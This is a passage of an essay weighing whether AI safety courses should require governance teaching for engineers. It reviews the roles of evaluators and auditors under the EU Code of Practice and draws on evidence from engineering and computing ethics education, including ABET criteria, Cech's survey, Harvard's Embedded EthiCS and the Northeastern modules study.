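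Evaluators at government institutes work closer to policy, but the UK figures suggest that the institute there still hires mainly for technical skills. An evaluator there can ask the policy staff what decision her test is for. At the EU's AI Office, where an evaluation can lead to a demand for corrections, she would also need to know which legal obligation she was checking.

External auditors need policy knowledge most. An Illinois auditor must be independent, have appropriate experience and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). Auditors judge compliance, so they have to know the requirements. Even if an audit firm split the work between a lawyer and an engineer, the engineer would have to understand what the developer committed to in its framework before deciding which tests to inspect.

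Outside evaluators can also put themselves at risk by breaking certain rules. The Code protects independent evaluators from a company's retaliation for testing its model or publishing findings, but only if, for instance, they don't deliberately and unlawfully access sensitive user data and they follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. An evaluator who publishes immediately because she doesn't know about the procedure could lose the protection.

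More engineers may soon need policy knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. DLA Piper notes that a bipartisan draft of a federal law would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar system. However, Illinois was the only state with an audit requirement in July, and the federal text was only a discussion draft. A course designer who requires audit law now would have to guess how many of these jobs will appear.

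Technical advisers need the most policy knowledge but may benefit least from a short course. Teichman's interviewees said that much of what matters, such as political timing and how to work with a bureaucracy, comes only from experience in government. Some advisers are chosen for their technical expertise. The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and has a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Officials can explain the law to a computer scientist they chose for other skills.

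Engineers can also take part in policy without changing jobs. Employees of AI companies did so in 2026 by signing a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is evidence that some technical staff want a say in the rules, which is a reason to offer them governance teaching. It is weak evidence that their jobs require this knowledge, because people can sign a letter as citizens.

### Lawyers, policy teams and training at work

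Large companies employ people whose job is to know the rules. The Code also requires signatories to define and assign four responsibilities for managing risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and information. A junior engineer may hold none of them, and can do her job well if the people who hold them tell her what they need.

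Specialists can also turn legal requirements into reusable documents. METR (2025), for example, released a template for the safety framework under the Code, with sections on evaluation teams, rigorous testing and the contents of Model Reports. A company can adapt such a template and give its engineers the two or three pages that concern them.

But a lawyer can only work with what engineers record and report. In the break-in example, the legal team would probably catch a missed deadline. It would be much less likely to notice that one attempt per network was too few, or that a new tool had made the test out of date. Lawyers could prevent both mistakes by giving the engineers a checklist before the test, but then the engineers would be learning a little governance on the job.

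Training at work suits this material well because it can cover the company's own framework and the current law. A course taken in early 2026 would have taught the old version of Article 4. However, AI safety organisations say they have little time to train people. Teichman found that they are short of senior researchers to supervise juniors, and the hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could lead work independently. But these complaints are mainly about research supervision, whereas someone can explain a reporting checklist in an hour.

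The argument about lawyers is weakest for people without one. An independent researcher who tests a company's model may have nobody to tell her about the disclosure procedure, and a small evaluation group may not have a legal team. They could learn the conditions from the company that gives them access, but it has an interest in how they report their findings.

MATS's own experience is a reason not to make everyone attend. Its third cohort had to go to seminars, and valued them less on average than the next two cohorts, for whom they were optional. Scholars who had to read an AI safety curriculum and join discussion groups also valued this less than those who were given a similar reading list as optional reading. The cohorts differed in other ways, people who choose to attend a seminar are likely to rate it higher, and ratings don't measure how much anyone learned. But the scholars were the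 kind of people a governance requirement would affect, and MATS concluded that mandatory sessions took time from their research and removed their choice about how to spend it.

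## What engineering and computing education shows about required teaching

MATS could compare how scholars rated compulsory and optional seminars, but nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of AI safety courses with and without required governance teaching. The closest evidence comes from university degrees in engineering and computing, which have covered ethics, law and the public effects of technology for years. Researchers have measured some of the results.

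### What the degrees have to include

ABET, an American organisation that accredits university programmes, states many of its requirements as abilities that graduates should have. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) lists seven such abilities for reviews in 2026–27, and two are close to governance. One is the ability to design solutions with public health, safety and welfare in mind. The other is the ability to recognise ethical and professional responsibilities and consider how engineering solutions affect society.

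Engineering students must also complete a major design project that uses engineering standards and accounts for several constraints. ABET's examples include law, policy and regulations, but also cost, aesthetics and usability. A student could therefore design a pump that meets a published standard and a budget, and graduate without having studied any regulation. Standards are the only one of the four parts of governance content that every engineering student is sure to encounter.

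The requirements for computing degrees are nearly the opposite. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* requires graduates to be able to make judgements "based on legal and ethical principles", and the curriculum to cover the effects of computing on people, organisations and society. It doesn't require the final project to use a standard.

ABET prescribes no specific courses for engineering or computing degrees. A university can offer a separate ethics class, add modules to technical classes or put the material into projects, as long as it regularly assesses whether students have acquired the required abilities. An AI safety programme could similarly ask participants to relate their final project to a testing standard or a company's safety framework, then check whether they did it well. This would take few teaching hours, but it suits evaluation projects much better than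 interpretability projects, which may have no relevant standard.

According to CSAB (2026), a computing organisation that works with ABET, ABET's computing commission approved criteria specifically for AI and machine learning programmes in July 2026. The final vote is due on 6 November, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027. The commission also proposed changes for all computing degrees, which would add the responsible use of AI to the required topics and define "professional responsibilities" for the first time. CSAB expects ABET to decide on these changes in autumn 2027. They would not necessarily require students to learn about regulation, because responsible use could mean little more than checking a chatbot's answers.

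The other requirement is really a recommendation, since universities decide how far to follow it. Three professional societies publish guidelines for computer science degrees about once a decade. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj et al., 2024), divides the subject into 17 areas, one of which is Society, Ethics, and the Profession. It also includes this material in most of the other areas, so a student might discuss privacy in a database class.

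*Body of Knowledge*, the guidelines' table of hours, gives the area 18 core hours for topics that every graduate must know and 14 more for students who go deeper. The 18 hours are just under 7% of the core. Artificial intelligence gets 12 core hours and security gets six. Core time for this material has grown only slightly since the previous edition, from 2013. That edition gave the area's predecessor 16 core hours, according to ACM's *SEP*, and let universities leave out some of the topics in five of them.

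Part of those 18 hours covers law. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, the task force's list of core topics, includes intellectual property, liability for faulty software and computer crime. It also covers the effects of AI on civic life, such as facial recognition and policing software, but has no topic on AI regulation, compute or treaties. The task force finished in January 2024, before the EU's AI Act became law. The most useful topic for an AI safety engineer may be how to recognise and report designs, systems or conduct that could break the law or a professional code. This comes close to the modest goal of teaching engineers to notice a legal question and know whom to ask.

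### Engineering students' concern for the public

A requirement can exist for years without having its intended effect. Erin Cech, a sociologist then at Rice University, studied whether engineering students came to care more about public welfare during their degrees. She surveyed more than 300 students at a large state university, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college (NSPE, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014). They answered questions once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation (EdTech Magazine, 2013).

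In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech argues that students' interest in public welfare may decline during an engineering degree. She tracked how important students thought it was to meet their professional and ethical responsibilities, to understand the consequences of technology, to understand how people use machines, and to be socially conscious. These students had learned their profession's code of ethics, which tells engineers to take public safety and welfare seriously.

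According to *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, the students saw ethical and social issues and the policy implications of engineering as less central to their programmes than mathematics and science. Cech blames a culture in which engineers treat technical and social work as separate and value the social part less. She told IEEE Spectrum, in *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, that a single ethics class, set apart from what some people regard as the real engineering, may be part of the problem. Many AI safety courses put governance in one week near the end, which could give engineers the impression that it is less central than the technical material.

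This explanation is plausible, but her survey can't establish it. She followed only engineering students, so students in other subjects might have lost interest too as they got older and started looking for jobs. The engineering students' concern might also have fallen further without the code of ethics.

Comparing the four colleges also leaves it unclear how much a programme influences its students. Some colleges emphasised social issues more than others, but their students' beliefs varied little, and more emphasis did not readily lead to more concern. In slides about the study, however, Cech says that a programme's emphases do influence students. Both could be true if the influence depends on how each student sees the programme. But students who already care about public welfare may notice more of the teaching about it, so their concern could also affect how they see the programme.

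### Ethics modules inside computing courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme tries to avoid that separation by putting short ethics sessions into ordinary computer science courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports on the pilot, in which students filled in a short survey after each session. More than 80% in every course agreed that the session was interesting, and more than 80% in all but two courses wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. Faculty said the sessions were only a modest burden.

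The Harvard survey is good evidence that computing students will tolerate this kind of teaching and often enjoy it. The published results are about students' interest, so they don't show that the students learned anything.

Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) tested a similar programme at Northeastern University more carefully in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. They wanted to correct several beliefs that many students in their classes held: that technology is a neutral tool, that a compliance team can deal with any moral problem later, and that an engineer only has to check what the law allows. The second belief resembles the case for separate tracks, although people who favour separate tracks want engineers to pass problems on to specialists, not ignore them.

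In autumn 2021, two philosophers taught the modules in seven classes. In the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence course, students spent 100 minutes on the choices a self-driving car might face in a crash. They worked out whose interests were at stake and suggested technical or policy measures to reduce the conflicts. In a second 100-minute session, they looked for sources of bias in facial recognition and in a tool for screening families. Including about an hour of homework afterwards, the module took around four hours and 20 minutes, about as long as BlueDot's 2024 session on technical governance.

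Students rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale before and after the module. One extra statement, about how sure they had been of their choice of subject before university, served as a check. The module could not have affected that earlier certainty, so any change in the ratings for that statement would be noise or a flaw in the survey.

| Statement, paraphrased | Before | After | Change |
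|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Check: I was sure of my subject before university | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

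Students' responses to all four target statements moved in the hoped-for direction, but responses to the second and fourth moved no more than the check. On the other two, students clearly became more likely to see values in technical choices and less likely to think the law settles moral questions.

Kopec and colleagues report the size of these changes as rank-biserial correlations. To calculate one, they rank the students whose answers changed by how much they changed, then add up the ranks in each direction:

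$$r = \frac{\text{ranks in the hoped-for direction} - \text{ranks in the other direction}}{\text{all ranks}}.$$

For the first statement, $r$ was 0.43, so a little over 70% of the ranked movement was in the hoped-for direction and the rest went the other way. This is a real but modest effect for about four hours of teaching.

The fourth statement matters most for the idea that engineers should know when to ask a specialist. Students' answers to it barely changed, but 61% had already chosen the strongest answer before the module, so there was little room for improvement. Afterwards, students tended to agree that they would be better able to find help with ethical problems at work, with an average of 3.88. They mostly denied that the module had improved their programming, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. But their answer about finding help was a prediction, made within weeks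 of the class.

The study had no comparison group of similar students who skipped the module. Of 431 students enrolled, 189 remained after the researchers removed people who had rushed, missed the sessions or filled in the wrong surveys. Kopec and colleagues think these exclusions probably weakened their results. The exclusions could also have made the module look better, if the students who rushed or stayed away cared least about it.

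### Separate courses and modules compared

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* claims that stand-alone ethics modules "demonstrably underperform" because students don't apply codes of conduct to technical decisions. It recommends bias audits in machine learning classes and privacy analysis in database classes. This is sensible, because an engineer who has practised looking for a problem while building something is more likely to look for it next time. But neither Kopec and colleagues nor Cech compared students who took a separate course with similar students who had modules in their technical classes, so their studies can't show which works better.

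There is also evidence that ethics courses can work. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017) combines 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, covering 106 courses and 10,069 people. It found sizeable benefits and considerable improvement over the previous decade. This doesn't contradict Cech, who studied whole degrees rather than the effect of a particular course. A good class could raise students' concern, and other experiences during the four years could then reduce it.

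Regardless of these results, modules have the practical advantage that the technical teacher doesn't have to know the subject. At Northeastern the philosophers taught the sessions themselves, often after little consultation with the computing teachers, and this took up about one course's worth of their teaching loads. A university with dozens of computing classes can share such specialists among them, but a four-week bootcamp or a volunteer reading group can't easily do the same.

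Adding law to a technical course can also leave one of the two subjects with too little coverage. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) reports early findings from six courses. The courses on fairness in machine learning and on ethics for language processing connected specific techniques to harms such as profiling, while the course with law in its title was among those that more often discussed AI systems in general terms. Six courses are too few for a firm conclusion, and the findings concern course content rather than what students learned. But an engineer who needs to know what a law requires of a particular test may get little help from a course that never examines a test closely.

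### Attitudes, knowledge and conduct

Much of the argument about which teaching works depends on what researchers measure. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a review of 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020, concludes that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately. For example, if a hypothetical course raised test scores by 0.8 standard deviations but had no effect on conduct, averaging the two effects would give 0.4, which would look like a moderate success at both.

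Cech measured beliefs, the Harvard survey measured interest, and Kopec and colleagues measured attitudes and students' opinions of their own progress. None tested whether students could spot a problem in an unfamiliar design, and none observed what graduates did at work. Cech's last survey, 18 months after graduation, comes closest, but it still measured beliefs.

Most evidence about conduct comes from research ethics, and it is less encouraging. According to *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research*, studies of whether ethics education reduces research misconduct have had mixed results. One study it cites linked misconduct to researchers' feeling that they knew too little about research ethics. Ignorance may lead to misconduct, or people who have broken a rule may realise afterwards how little they knew.

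Course designers could test knowledge directly without a very large study. *AI Governance in Higher Education*, for example, asks universities to assess the quality of students' governance documents and publish the results. For an AI safety course, organisers could randomly assign engineers to a governance unit or an extra technical unit. Three months later, they could give everyone the same model release plan, which contains a legal problem, and count how many in each group notice it.

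Suppose 40% would notice without the governance unit and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

people, or nearly 190 in total. If the organisers lost as large a share as the Northeastern study did, they would have to start with about 430. A small bootcamp would need many rounds to reach that number, but a large online course might manage it in one or two.

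### Applying these results to AI safety courses

Ethics teaching has had mixed results on misconduct, but that is probably a weak reason to doubt that teaching engineers reporting rules would help. Someone who fabricates data usually knows it is wrong, so another class on honesty may not stop her. An engineer who gives a regulator an incomplete record may not know the rule, and a ten-minute explanation could fix that. The mixed results are a better reason to doubt that a lecture will change which projects engineers choose, because salary, interest and the jobs on offer also affect that choice.

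Volunteers on AI safety courses differ from degree students too. Most of them already think AI could be dangerous, and many may already think governance matters, as Byrnes believes established researchers do. If so, a unit meant to persuade them would probably achieve less than the Northeastern modules did, because they would have even less room to change their attitudes than the Northeastern students had. But they chose to study the subject, so they may remember more of the facts than a student who needs the credit. The gradual decline that Cech found is also less of a worry for them, because their courses last weeks rather than years.

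The positive results concern students' attitudes rather than their conduct, so they look better than they are. A student can agree that designers should consider the moral effects of each choice, then take a job where nobody gives her time to do it. Kopec and colleagues say that only a much longer study, following students into work, could support firm conclusions about the benefits to society. Two of the researchers also taught the modules they were evaluating. The team made its hypotheses public in advance, which limits how far they could have favoured their own teaching in the analysis, but other teachers might not get the same results.
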